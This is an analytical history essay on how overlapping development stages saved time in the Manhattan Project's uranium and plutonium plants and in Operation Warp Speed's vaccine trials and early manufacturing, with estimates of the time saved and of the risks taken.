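When operators tested the magnet coils in late October, they found the insulation far weaker than it should have been. Welds failed, vacuum tanks leaked, and for weeks hardly any calutron held a steady beam. In early December the operators shut down the track, opened some of the coils, and found that rust and sediment in the cooling oil had caused short circuits. Groves visited on 15 December and sent the magnets back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, which cleaned and rewound them with wider gaps. Y-12's history, *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, quotes him calling the failure "entirely inexcusable".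 He had learned that one of Ernest Lawrence's cyclotrons had suffered from similar trouble.

A complete pilot racetrack would probably have caught the fault. A smaller trial was evidently not enough, because an experimental calutron unit had first run at Oak Ridge on 17 August and the coils still failed in the autumn. In practice the first production track served as the pilot. P2 InfoHouse's *Calutrons for the Manhattan Project* describes Y-12 as prototype centre, pilot plant and production plant in one. For the next two tracks, which were already partly installed, engineers took out the oil pipes, cleaned off the rust in a specially built pickling plant and added filters.

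The second track started on 15 January 1944, and within a week all its calutrons had worked, if only briefly. It remained very hard to maintain. Each time a crew broke the vacuum to make a repair, they needed up to 30 hours to pump the tank down again, and one tank could not be pumped down because there was a dead mouse in it.

The rust therefore caused a delay of about two and a half months, counted from the planned start of the first track to the actual start of the second. Other faults helped to stretch the delay to four months before the first four tracks ran together. Gosling gives no separate cost for the repairs, which would be hard to isolate because the plant kept growing. According to Y-12, the number of calutron buildings grew from the three planned when construction began to nine.

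The magnets had to be redone, and so did the Beta machines, which did the second step of enrichment. These machines separated uranium so poorly when they opened in March 1944 that they needed a complete redesign. A construction history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation in charge, describes a new group of chemical buildings, one of them six storeys high, meant to prepare K-25's slightly enriched uranium for the first-step Alpha machines. The Army stopped work on the buildings in June 1945 because K-25's product no longer needed the Alpha step.

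### A factory without its main part

K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, was a bigger gamble than Y-12 because its builders did not have the barrier the process depended on. According to Smyth's chapter *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, at the end of 1941 scientists had shown only in principle, with a single-stage unit, that diffusion could separate uranium isotopes. When the committee approved a full-scale plant a year later, the researchers at Columbia University had not produced any uranium-235, and there was serious doubt whether anyone could make enough reliable barrier before the war ended.

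Builders nevertheless began preparing the site for K-25's power station in June 1943 and in September started on the main plant, fifty four-storey buildings in a U shape half a mile long. In early 1944 manufacturers still could not make barrier of the right quality, so Groves ordered a crash programme to produce so much that the small usable share might be enough. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

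Percival Keith led Kellex, the company that designed K-25. In the Nuclear Museum's *Percival Keith's Interview*, he credits the switch from flat barriers to tubes with helping to finish the plant. By March 1945, K-25 was working well.

If Groves had waited for a usable barrier before starting the main plant, he would have waited from September 1943 until at least the middle of 1944. K-25 would have started up in 1946, at least about ten months later than it did. The formula for overlaps gives an idea of whether the gamble was reasonable. The plant cost $458 million to build. Suppose that in 1943 the barrier had an even chance of arriving in time, and that without it the whole sum would have been lost. Starting early was then worthwhile if each month saved was worth more than about $46 million. If the barrier had only one chance in ten, each month had to be worth more than about $412 million.

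The war was costing the United States roughly $6 billion a month in prices of the time. A month gained at K-25 was worth that much only if it ended the war a month sooner, which nobody could promise. But even on the pessimistic estimate, a month gained had to be worth only about 7 per cent of that amount to break even. If K-25 had failed, the loss would not have been total, because S-50 could still have used the power station's steam.

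### The reactor that kept stopping

Fermi placed the first uranium slug in Hanford's B reactor on 13 September 1944. Just after midnight on 27 September, the reactor reached a higher power than any chain reaction before it. After three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. The next morning the reaction started again, and the power climbed to its earlier level and then fell again.

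The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very readily. As the reactor ran, xenon built up and absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume. The effect grows with power, which is why X-10, the pilot reactor, could run for most of a year without clearly revealing the problem.

DuPont's habit of building in a margin helped. Its engineers had given the reactor many extra fuel channels, over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious. The operators could now load these channels too, and the additional uranium supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. They discharged the first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day. Only part of those three months was a delay, because the uranium had to spend time in the reactor anyway.

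Without the spare channels, DuPont would probably have needed to build a modified reactor. Rebuilding the old one would have been very difficult, since radiation made many of its parts inaccessible once it had run. The B reactor had taken seven months from the first work on its base to the loading of fuel. At that pace, a replacement begun in October 1944 would have been ready around May 1945, and its plutonium would have reached Los Alamos around September, a month after the bombing of Nagasaki.

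Smyth conceded in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that designing the plutonium plant during the research had led to some confusion and inefficiency. Scientists had to study every possible cause of failure, however unlikely, and he expected that much of what they found between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never serve its original purpose. Not all of this work should be counted as waste, because a precaution can look unnecessary until it is needed, as the extra fuel channels did until September 1944.

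### Plutonium and the gun

The most dangerous assumption was that plutonium bombs would have the same properties as uranium bombs. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, Groves recalls that he and the scientists were willing to assume this. When DuPont began designing the plant, nobody had measured whether plutonium gives off neutrons when it fissions, and without them there can be no chain reaction. Los Alamos confirmed in July 1943 that it does.

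The laboratory planned to use a gun for both materials. A gun bomb fires one piece of material into another, and together they are large enough to explode. The pieces must meet fast, at up to 3,000 feet per second, because a stray neutron can start the reaction while they are still approaching. If that happens, they melt or blow apart and the bomb fizzles.

Chemists could remove the impurities in plutonium that produce stray neutrons, but not plutonium-240, an isotope that forms when plutonium in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons of its own. Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, but the first available samples came from a cyclotron, not a reactor. In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first plutonium from X-10 and found a rate of spontaneous fission five times as high as in the cyclotron samples. Three months of further measurements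 confirmed this, and on 17 July the project's leaders decided to stop work on the plutonium gun.

By then the first reactor and the first chemical separation plant at Hanford were nearly finished, and a second reactor was half built. There was no workable bomb design that could use the plutonium they would produce. It still made sense to carry on, because the money already spent could not be recovered and finishing the plant kept open the chance of a second kind of weapon.

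That weapon depended on implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. Oppenheimer and Groves had decided at the outset not to rely on one bomb design, so a small group had worked on implosion since 1943 as a backup for the plutonium gun. For months the work got little attention, and Seth Neddermeyer, who ran the early tests, struggled to make the material collapse evenly. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested compressing the plutonium much faster, which would make the collapse more even, leave stray neutrons too little time to spoil the explosion, and require less plutonium. Oppenheimer then put the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky on the problem.

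By July 1944 Los Alamos had a theory of implosion, experimental results and people who knew the subject. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He told Groves that for the next month he would keep the plutonium gun project ready to resume, in case the measurements were wrong. Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every machinist he could find. The laboratory froze the design around the end of February 1945 and tested the bomb on 16 July, a year after the gun had failed.

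Implosion could keep the Hanford plutonium plant useful because it did not share the gun's weakness, as a second gun design would have. It was also cheap to keep developing compared with the plant, which cost $390 million. All of Los Alamos cost only about $75 million, and implosion was a minor part of its work before 1944.

Some of the credit belongs to X-10, whose samples revealed the problem ten months before Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos. If DuPont had given way and built no pilot reactor, the laboratory might have learned about it only in February 1945. Making implosion work would have taken another year, so there would have been no plutonium bomb until 1946.

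### How much time the overlap saved

No one ran the Manhattan Project a second time in the normal order, so the saving has to be estimated. One way is to ask how long each builder would have waited for the result that mattered most:

| Plant | Construction began | Result to wait for | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | February 1943 | An experimental calutron unit works (August 1943) | 6 months |
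| K-25 | September 1943 | A usable barrier exists (after mid-1944) | At least 10 months |
| Hanford | August 1943 | X-10 produces plutonium (November 1943) | 3 months |
| Hanford | August 1943 | Los Alamos settles on a plutonium bomb (February 1945) | 18 months |

These waits can't be added together, because the plants were built at the same time. For plutonium, the last row determines the delay. Almost 23 months passed between groundbreaking for the B reactor and the test in New Mexico. If DuPont had waited to break ground until March 1945, when there was a bomb design that could use the plutonium, the same pace would have led to a test in January 1947. A bomb using uranium enriched at Y-12, without K-25, would have been ready sooner.

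A year and a half is therefore a fair but rough guess for plutonium. It may be too low, because a strict sequence would also have included proper pilot plants, and Los Alamos might have worked less frantically with no plutonium on the way. But builders who already knew about rust and xenon would have lost less time to them, so the guess may also be too high. Lenfle believes the bomb would have taken years longer without the urgency, but he has in mind a project that did more basic research first. Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Groves wrote that DuPont had needed many years to mass-produce nylon, which was simple by comparison.

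The cost of the overlap is even less certain, but it can hardly have been decisive. If a fifth of the project's spending on plant, or about $276 million, went on rework, that would be less than the war cost in a day and a half.

Some steps could not overlap. At the B reactor, workers needed from February to mid-May 1944 to build the base and shield, another month to stack the graphite and close the top, and two more for wiring and pipes. Chemists could extract the plutonium only after the uranium had spent weeks in the reactor and several more in storage while its most intense radioactivity decayed. The metallurgists at Los Alamos had to wait until May 1945 for enough plutonium to work with. It took 17 months to get from the reactor's base to the test.

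Groves was able to skip one last step, a full test, for the uranium bomb that the Army dropped on Hiroshima, because Los Alamos was so confident in its gun design. Oppenheimer insisted on a full test of the implosion bomb, although it would use up scarce plutonium, and Groves reluctantly agreed to wait for the result.

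## Operation Warp Speed: overlapping the vaccine trials

The United States health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, a programme to speed up the development and supply of Covid-19 vaccines. They wanted 300 million doses, the first by January 2021, although a new vaccine has typically taken about ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Vaccine developers had less freedom to guess than General Groves, who could start building early because a wrong guess about a plant mostly cost money, whereas they give their product to healthy people.

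Government scientists compared more than 70 vaccine candidates, and the programme backed six, based on three technologies. Pfizer, with its partner BioNTech, and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Janssen and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, altered so that it could not reproduce. The vaccines from Novavax and from Sanofi, which worked with GSK, contained the protein itself. Pfizer ran its main trial without the programme's support but had a contract to supply doses.

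Officials chose different platforms so that a problem with one would not stop the others. But all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. If immunity to the spike had not protected people, all six would have failed.

### The usual order

Developers first study a vaccine in cells and animals to see whether it looks safe and provokes an immune response. In phase 1 they give it to healthy volunteers, usually fewer than 100, and watch for side effects as they raise the dose. In phase 2 they give it to dozens or hundreds of people to settle the dose and the schedule. Phase 3 usually involves thousands of people and is the first trial large enough to show whether the vaccine prevents disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

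Companies usually run the phases in sequence, with some overlap. Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their financial risk. The later phases are the most expensive, and each phase gives a better idea of whether the next will succeed.

### What the companies overlapped

For *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), GAO sent all six companies a questionnaire, interviewed them and checked their answers against documents where it could. By January 2021, five of the six had begun phase 3, all before completing phase 1.

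Overlapping the trials was less reckless than it sounds. In a phase 1 trial, researchers learn about immediate side effects and antibodies within weeks, but the trial is complete only when they have finished following the last volunteer, which can take many months. All six companies collected this early data from a small number of people before giving their vaccines to thousands.

The companies also overlapped animal and human studies. At least half of them started phase 1 before finishing certain animal studies of safety and efficacy. Some relied on results from other vaccines made with the same platform, and some ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. One company decided that it did not need a new toxicology study for Covid-19 because more than ten earlier studies of its platform had raised no safety concerns. In January 2021 researchers were still working on animal studies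 of vaccines that had already reached late-stage trials.

Companies also saved time between phases. One told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. Because the company still reviewed the results before going ahead, it gave up much less protection than it would have by skipping the review.

Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in one continuous trial, which began on 29 April 2020, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. That was 16 days before the government announced Operation Warp Speed. The whole path from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation took 336 days:

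| Stage of the Pfizer vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, first animal studies and preparation | 10 January to 29 April | 110 |
| Early human trials | 29 April to 27 July | 89 |
| Main trial, until Pfizer applied to the FDA | 27 July to 20 November | 116 |
| FDA review | 20 November to 11 December | 21 |

Moderna started its main trial on the same day as Pfizer, applied for authorisation on 30 November and received it on 18 December. AstraZeneca began its American phase 3 trial later, in August, followed by Janssen in September, Novavax at the end of December and Sanofi in May 2021. By August 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines, those of Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen, according to GAO's online tracker.

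GAO considered only one of the three platforms proven, the protein platform used by Novavax and Sanofi, because protein vaccines against hepatitis B and other diseases were already in use. A cautious government that backed only this platform would have chosen a slower one, the kind of mistake Conant had feared in 1942.

### Waiting for infections

Pfizer's main trial enrolled 43,548 people aged 16 or over at 152 sites in six countries. Researchers gave about half of them the vaccine and the rest a placebo, in two doses three weeks apart, and then had to wait for some of them to catch Covid-19. Starting a week after the second dose, they counted 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 per cent of cases. In Moderna's trial of 30,420 people, there were 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94 per cent.

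The number of cases in such a trial depends on how many people take part, how long they are exposed and how common the infection is. Money can buy more participants, but the epidemic largely determines the infection rate. Pfizer's placebo group had about 73 cases per 1,000 people per year, and the average volunteer had spent only about six and a half weeks at risk in the period when cases counted. If infections had been a fifth as common, Pfizer would have needed either to follow the same volunteers for about six more months or to recruit five times as many people, roughly 218,000, to get as many cases.

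For the trials it supported, the programme used forecasts of infections in each county to choose sites where the virus was likely to be spreading. Its planners also made the trials large enough to give a final result within six months. Pfizer and Moderna both applied to the FDA after about four months, because the surge in infections in the second half of 2020 made the vaccines quicker to test as well as more urgent. In Moderna's placebo group, the case rate over the whole blinded period, which ran into March 2021, was 137 per 1,000 people per year, nearly twice the rate in Pfizer's trial up to mid-November.

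It also takes surprisingly few cases to show that a very effective vaccine works. The FDA wanted an efficacy of at least 50 per cent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 per cent. Suppose Pfizer had seen only 21 cases, 1 in the vaccine group and 20 in the placebo group. A vaccine that was just 30 per cent effective would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand trials. By mid-November Pfizer had 170 cases, far more than it needed to show that the vaccine worked. The extra cases still helped to show how well it protected older people, because only 20 of the 170 were in people aged 65 or over.

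By then the tighter limit was probably the safety follow-up. Before authorising a vaccine for emergency use, the FDA wanted a median of two months of data after the second dose. With three weeks between doses, each volunteer needed about 12 weeks, out of the 16 and a half between the start of Pfizer's main trial and its application. Moderna's volunteers needed another week because its doses were four weeks apart. Spending more on trial sites could speed up enrolment but not shorten the follow-up.

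The FDA could shorten this wait by asking for less evidence. For a full licence it typically expects at least six months of follow-up, although most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. The emergency rule therefore saved up to four months by leaving some questions for later.

Janssen's vaccine needed only one dose, which should have saved several weeks. But Janssen took 136 days from the start of its main trial to its application, 20 more than Pfizer. Part of the delay came from a pause in dosing after a serious adverse event, while an independent safety board and the FDA reviewed the data.

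### How much of the speed came from earlier research

The companies built on earlier research when they started in January 2020. The spike protein is unstable and changes shape when the virus enters a cell, so a vaccine works best if it presents the immune system with the shape the protein has before entry. In 2013, researchers found a way to hold a protein from another respiratory virus in its earlier shape. By 2017, they had found that changing two amino acids in a coronavirus spike could do the same. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus, vaccine designers could make the same two changes almost immediately.

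The platforms were older too, and all six companies told GAO that experience with their platform had helped with steps they would normally repeat for each new vaccine. None of the three platforms required growing the dangerous virus itself.

At a rough guess, the same vaccine would have taken Pfizer about 14 months longer than the actual 11 if the company had spent six months instead of three weeks on reviews after each of phases 1 and 2, and had then waited for six months of follow-up instead of two. Finishing phase 1 and the animal studies before moving on, and a slower FDA review, might have added another year. The vaccine would then have taken about three years, still seven years less than usual.

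Overlapping and hurrying the trials therefore explain perhaps two of the nine years that Pfizer saved. Earlier research probably explains much of the rest, but most vaccine developers also have less money and less reason to hurry, and they often test against diseases that infect fewer people. The ten-year figure also covers very different vaccines, including some for which nobody knew the right target at the start.

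The two savings are hard to separate because the earlier research made the overlap possible. A company with ten clean toxicology studies could reasonably begin human trials before the next one was finished. In the formula for overlaps, the research raised *p*, the probability that the early stage would succeed, which lowered the expected cost of each overlap.

Good earlier research did not guarantee an effective vaccine, however. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, also used mRNA and the stabilised spike, but its vaccine was only 47 per cent effective. Its lower dose or its different RNA chemistry may have been to blame. AstraZeneca left out the two stabilising changes but reported 76 per cent efficacy in its American trial. These trials took place at different times and faced different variants, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But a government that had trusted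 the earlier research enough to skip phase 3 could have vaccinated millions of people with a product like CureVac's.

### What the haste left unknown

One company told GAO that it had not had time to look for the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working, and accepted that it might be higher than necessary. This looks sensible given CureVac's result, since too low a dose could have ruined the whole trial. But if half the dose would have worked as well, the same amount of vaccine could have protected twice as many people while it was scarce.

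The trials also did not establish whether one dose would protect people well enough for a while. Two doses went to 98 per cent of participants in Pfizer's trial and 92 per cent in Moderna's, and researchers had followed the others only briefly. Between the first and second doses, Pfizer counted 39 cases in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 52 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 68 per cent. That figure probably understates the protection from one dose, because it includes cases from about the first 12 days, before the vaccine had begun to work.

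A health service with too few doses needed a more precise estimate of how well one dose worked. Two doses were 95 per cent effective, so giving one dose each to two people would prevent more cases than giving both to one person, at least in the short run, if a single dose were more than 47.5 per cent effective. In Pfizer's data, the margin of error for one-dose efficacy extended well above and below that figure. A trial with a third group, who received one dose, could have settled the question, but it would have needed more volunteers. The FDA told doctors to keep to the two-dose schedule because it did not have enough data on how strong the protection from one dose was or how long it lasted.

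Rare side effects became apparent only after authorisation. In January 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine and 2.5 per million for Moderna's. Later monitoring linked the adenovirus vaccines to rare blood clots and the mRNA vaccines to heart inflammation in younger people.

The trials missed the allergic reactions mainly because they were too small, rather than because they were rushed. Pfizer gave about 43,000 doses in its main trial, which would be expected to produce about half a case at the rate observed later. It also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Most of the reactions occurred within 15 minutes of the injection, so a longer trial of the same size would have been no more likely to reveal them. A trial likely to reveal them would have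 needed several hundred thousand people, far more than developers normally recruit.

Researchers could learn how long protection lasts only by waiting. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) acknowledges that when regulators first authorised the Pfizer vaccine, nobody had data beyond two months after vaccination. Pfizer had planned to follow the vaccine and placebo groups for two years. Once the vaccine proved highly effective, however, researchers could not fairly ask the placebo group to go without it, and as those volunteers accepted it, the trial lost its comparison group. Moderna's researchers could still report an efficacy of 93 per cent after a median of 5.3 months. Beyond that, they had to use less reliable comparisons between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the general population.

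### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants vaccines to be ready in far fewer than 336 days. It promotes the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make safe, effective and accessible vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat (CEPI, 2026).

Developers could not reach that target by repeating the 2020 process with more money. Two doses three weeks apart and two months of follow-up take about 82 days, which leaves 18 for designing the vaccine, making it, running the early trials, recruiting thousands of people and reviewing the results. A single-dose vaccine would leave 39 days. To meet the target, developers would need candidates that had passed phases 1 and 2 before the outbreak, or regulators would have to accept a quicker test, such as measuring antibodies, instead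 of waiting for infections.

An Ebola epidemic tested the idea in 2026. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI funded three vaccine candidates within two weeks, each using a different technology. In 14 days the Serum Institute of India made enough of the University of Oxford's vaccine for its first trials. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. By late August CEPI had added a fifth candidate, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

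But no vaccine had been approved by day 100, or by the start of December. The Oxford vaccine entered efficacy testing on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration. By coincidence, Pfizer's vaccine had also taken 199 days to go from genetic sequence to main trial. By 29 November the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

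More money might have helped here. In August Lurie and Kelland wrote that CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delays to the late-stage trials. The American government had committed about a hundred times as much to Covid-19 vaccines by the end of 2020, although that sum also covered production and distribution. Lurie and Kelland also pointed to weak disease surveillance and contact tracing. Surveillance and tracing matter for testing a vaccine as well as for using it, because the efficacy trial recruits the contacts of confirmed patients, and health workers have to find them first. Contacts are more likely than others to be infected, so recruiting them should produce an answer sooner.

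The same trial shows that having a vaccine ready is not enough to start efficacy testing quickly. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the trial began in October with Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against a related Ebola virus. Ervebo needed no new design and had passed its early safety trials long before, yet it too entered efficacy testing more than four months after the outbreak was declared.

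## Operation Warp Speed: making doses before approval

Finishing the vaccine trials early would have achieved much less if the companies had waited for the results before expanding production. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID-19* explains that vaccine production is complex and expensive, and that manufacturers typically scale it up only once they know a candidate works and regulators have approved it. They make small amounts earlier because the FDA reviews the manufacturing process as well as the vaccine. But building a full-sized plant before the results arrive is a considerable financial risk, especially, as *Vaccines for COVID-19* notes, if the plant has no other use.

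A company and a government face the same odds when they pay for doses before approval, but getting a vaccine a month sooner is worth far more to the government. The company gains an extra month of sales, but it cannot charge for most of what the country gains from fewer deaths and an earlier economic recovery. It therefore made sense for the American government to pay for early production that the companies might have put off.

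### Who carried the risk

The government used both push funding, which pays a company's costs in advance whatever the outcome, and pull funding, which pays only for a successful product. Five of the six companies (AstraZeneca, Janssen, Moderna, Novavax and Sanofi) received push funding. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive who led the programme's scientific work, said in BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) that the government took on 80 or 100 per cent of the financial risk of these companies' research and manufacturing. In return, he said, government officials had the final say on how the companies ran their trials.

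The government paid for much more than the vaccines themselves. In *Statement by General Gustave F. Perna* (2021), the programme's chief operating officer told a Senate committee that the spending covered building or refitting factories, installing equipment, hiring and training staff, buying raw materials and filling vials. The government also bought vials, syringes and needles for every candidate. The companies began the manufacturing work while their vaccines were still in animal studies or very early human trials.

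Pfizer received pull funding. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay it about $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, and took an option on 500 million more. Pfizer paid for its own trials and manufacturing. If the vaccine had failed, the government would have owed it nothing, and Pfizer would have had to write off the doses and perhaps much of the new capacity. Slaoui reckoned that 90 per cent of the programme's help to Pfizer was making this risk worth taking. The rest was help with supplies and distribution.

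Pfizer could survive a loss on that scale, but Moderna was much smaller and had never sold a product. A promise to buy its doses later would not by itself have paid for factories in the summer of 2020.

The government does not seem to have paid Pfizer much extra for carrying the risk. By March 2021 it had ordered 300 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Pfizer's doses cost $5.97 billion, or $19.90 each. Moderna's cost $4.94 billion, but the government had also given Moderna $954 million for development, which brings the total to $19.65 a dose. Pfizer probably accepted these terms partly because it expected to sell to other countries too.

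### Two vaccines of each type

Officials planned to back two vaccines on each of four platforms. The six companies used the mRNA, adenovirus and protein platforms. The programme never announced support for a vaccine on the fourth, a live virus that can still multiply in the body.

Using several platforms guarded against a flaw in any one technology, and backing two companies on each guarded against the failure of either company. A company with sound technology can still fail if its trial falls behind or its factory cannot make the vaccine reliably. Another reason for variety, according to Perna, was that different vaccines might suit different groups, such as older people or children.

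Officials also needed more than one success. They required each developer to show that it could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021, and they wanted 300 million in total in the first half of that year. If every company had made only the minimum, three would have had to succeed. In Nelson's example of the Air Force's search for a fighter, by contrast, a second good design had no use.

Each candidate also needed promising animal or early human data and had to be able to start its main trial between July and November 2020. These rules excluded slower projects that might have produced a better vaccine.

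The table shows how the six bets turned out. The sums are federal commitments up to February 2022, from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2022). The delivery figures run to mid-April 2023 and include updated boosters, from the CDC's *Vaccinations in the US* (2023).

| Company | Platform | Federal money committed | When the government paid | First US authorisation | Doses delivered in the US |
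|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $12.0bn | On success | 11 December 2020 | 590.7m |
| Moderna | mRNA | $9.6bn | In advance, then for doses | 18 December 2020 | 353.2m |
| Janssen | Adenovirus | $2.0bn | In advance | 27 February 2021 | 31.6m |
| AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | $1.6bn | In advance | None | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6bn | In advance | July 2022 | 1.3m |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.0bn | In advance | None | None |

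Sources disagree about two of these contracts. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed AstraZeneca's and Novavax's as purchases of doses only. A year later it included both companies among those with agreements for development and manufacturing, which fits Slaoui's account.

### Which bets paid

The two mRNA vaccines made up about 97 per cent of the doses delivered in the United States. Janssen's vaccine was a partial success. It arrived less than three months after Pfizer's, but the country received only about a third of the 100 million doses the government had ordered.

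The United States ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, but the company never obtained authorisation there. The vaccine worked, and many other countries used it. The American bet on it failed mainly because Pfizer and Moderna were producing enough doses by the spring of 2021 that Americans had little need of it.

The protein vaccines used the only platform that had already produced licensed vaccines, and they contributed almost nothing. Sanofi and GSK delivered no doses. Novavax obtained authorisation 19 months after Pfizer, and by April 2023 Americans had received 85,614 doses of its vaccine, fewer than one for every thousand the government had ordered. Manufacturing was at least part of the problem. Novavax told GAO in February 2021 that it had not finished scaling up and validating its production process, although its main trial had begun in December.

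The government committed about $5.2 billion to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, or 18 per cent of the total for the six companies. That share makes the programme look better than it was, because much of the money for Pfizer and Moderna bought extra doses after their vaccines had been shown to work. Based on March 2021 contract values, the share was about 27 per cent.

One failure was much cheaper. Merck and IAVI, a research organisation, received $38 million in separate federal support for another vaccine, which they abandoned in January 2021 after it proved insufficiently effective. The government had not ordered any doses.

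### What the totals count

Writers on Operation Warp Speed give its cost as $13 billion, $18 billion or more than $30 billion because they count different things at different dates.

The $18 billion is the estimated full value of the contracts announced for the six vaccines by 15 October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020). By that date the government had obligated, or legally committed, at least $10 billion. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a medical review, overstates this by saying that the government "provided" $18 billion. By the end of October the health department had obligated $13.3 billion for vaccines but paid out only $1.28 billion.

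The $13 billion is what the health and defence departments had obligated to the six companies by 31 December 2020, according to GAO's *The Funding*. The figure excludes almost $2 billion for antibody treatments. It is lower than the earlier $18 billion figure because it includes only binding commitments.

The largest totals include many later purchases. GAO counted obligations of at least $29.8 billion by 30 September 2021, for supplies and other services as well as vaccines. A Reuters story carried by Rappler put the investment at more than $30 billion. In February 2021, Perna had already mentioned contracts worth more than $31 billion, but he was describing an operation that bought treatments as well as vaccines.

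None of these totals measures how much money the government put at risk. The best guide is the $10 billion or more it had obligated by mid-October 2020, before the first efficacy results came in November. If that includes the $2 billion Pfizer order, which depended on success, roughly $8 billion was at risk. That figure may still overstate the possible loss, since officials could have cancelled some contracts before paying in full.

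### Promises and output

At the programme's launch in May 2020, Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. In November the health secretary, Alex Azar, expected 40 million, and officials later lowered the target to 20 million, according to the watchdog group American Oversight. By 30 December the programme had shipped about 12.4 million, according to CDC data reported by HSToday. Perna told the Senate that it had delivered more than 20 million by the end of the year, though he may have included doses that were ready but still in the warehouse.

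By 31 January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses to the government, 32 per cent of the 200 million they were contracted to supply by 31 March. To finish on time, they would have to release 2.3 million doses a day for the remaining 59 days. They had averaged about 1.2 million a day in the 51 days since the first authorisation, even counting doses made beforehand.

At first, though, a larger supply would not have helped much. By 30 December, health workers had given only about 2.8 million of the 12.4 million doses shipped. Slaoui blamed hospitals overwhelmed by the winter surge, poor preparation in the states and perhaps some reluctance among patients. The programme had expected each hospital to use the doses it asked for. He conceded that the states might have needed more support.

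The shortage was also temporary. In April 2021 GAO reported that the government expected to have enough vaccine for every adult by the end of May. By September the government had acquired more than 673 million doses of the three authorised vaccines.

Early production still saved time. Deliveries of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began within 24 hours of authorisation. A company that had waited for authorisation before preparing a factory would have had nothing to ship for months. Even an existing plant in Baltimore, which started before it was ready, took two months after receiving federal money to begin commercial production of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and about six months for Janssen's. Manufacturers then had to make and test the first batches.

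### Plants, people and plastic bags

Experts told GAO that most of the country's vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic. The programme could take capacity from other products or create more, but both took time, and production then builds up gradually. Capacity was also short for fill-finish, the final stage, in which manufacturers seal the vaccine into sterile vials or syringes. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised several expansion projects, including two extra production suites at one site. The government also gave the glassmaker Corning $204 million to add capacity for 164 million vials a year.

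The plants could not operate without skilled staff. One manufacturer struggled to hire middle and senior managers, who answer technical questions and are responsible for safety and quality. Officials sped up visas for foreign engineers who could install and test imported equipment. They also asked for 16 defence department staff to work as quality controllers at two plants until the owners could hire their own.

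The third problem was a shortage of supplies. Managers at one plant told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers could typically ship within a week before the pandemic. They had trouble finding reagents, certain chemicals, and the disposable plastic bags that line vaccine production tanks. A shortage of bags can hold up a plant worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and offering more money does little if every supplier has sold out.

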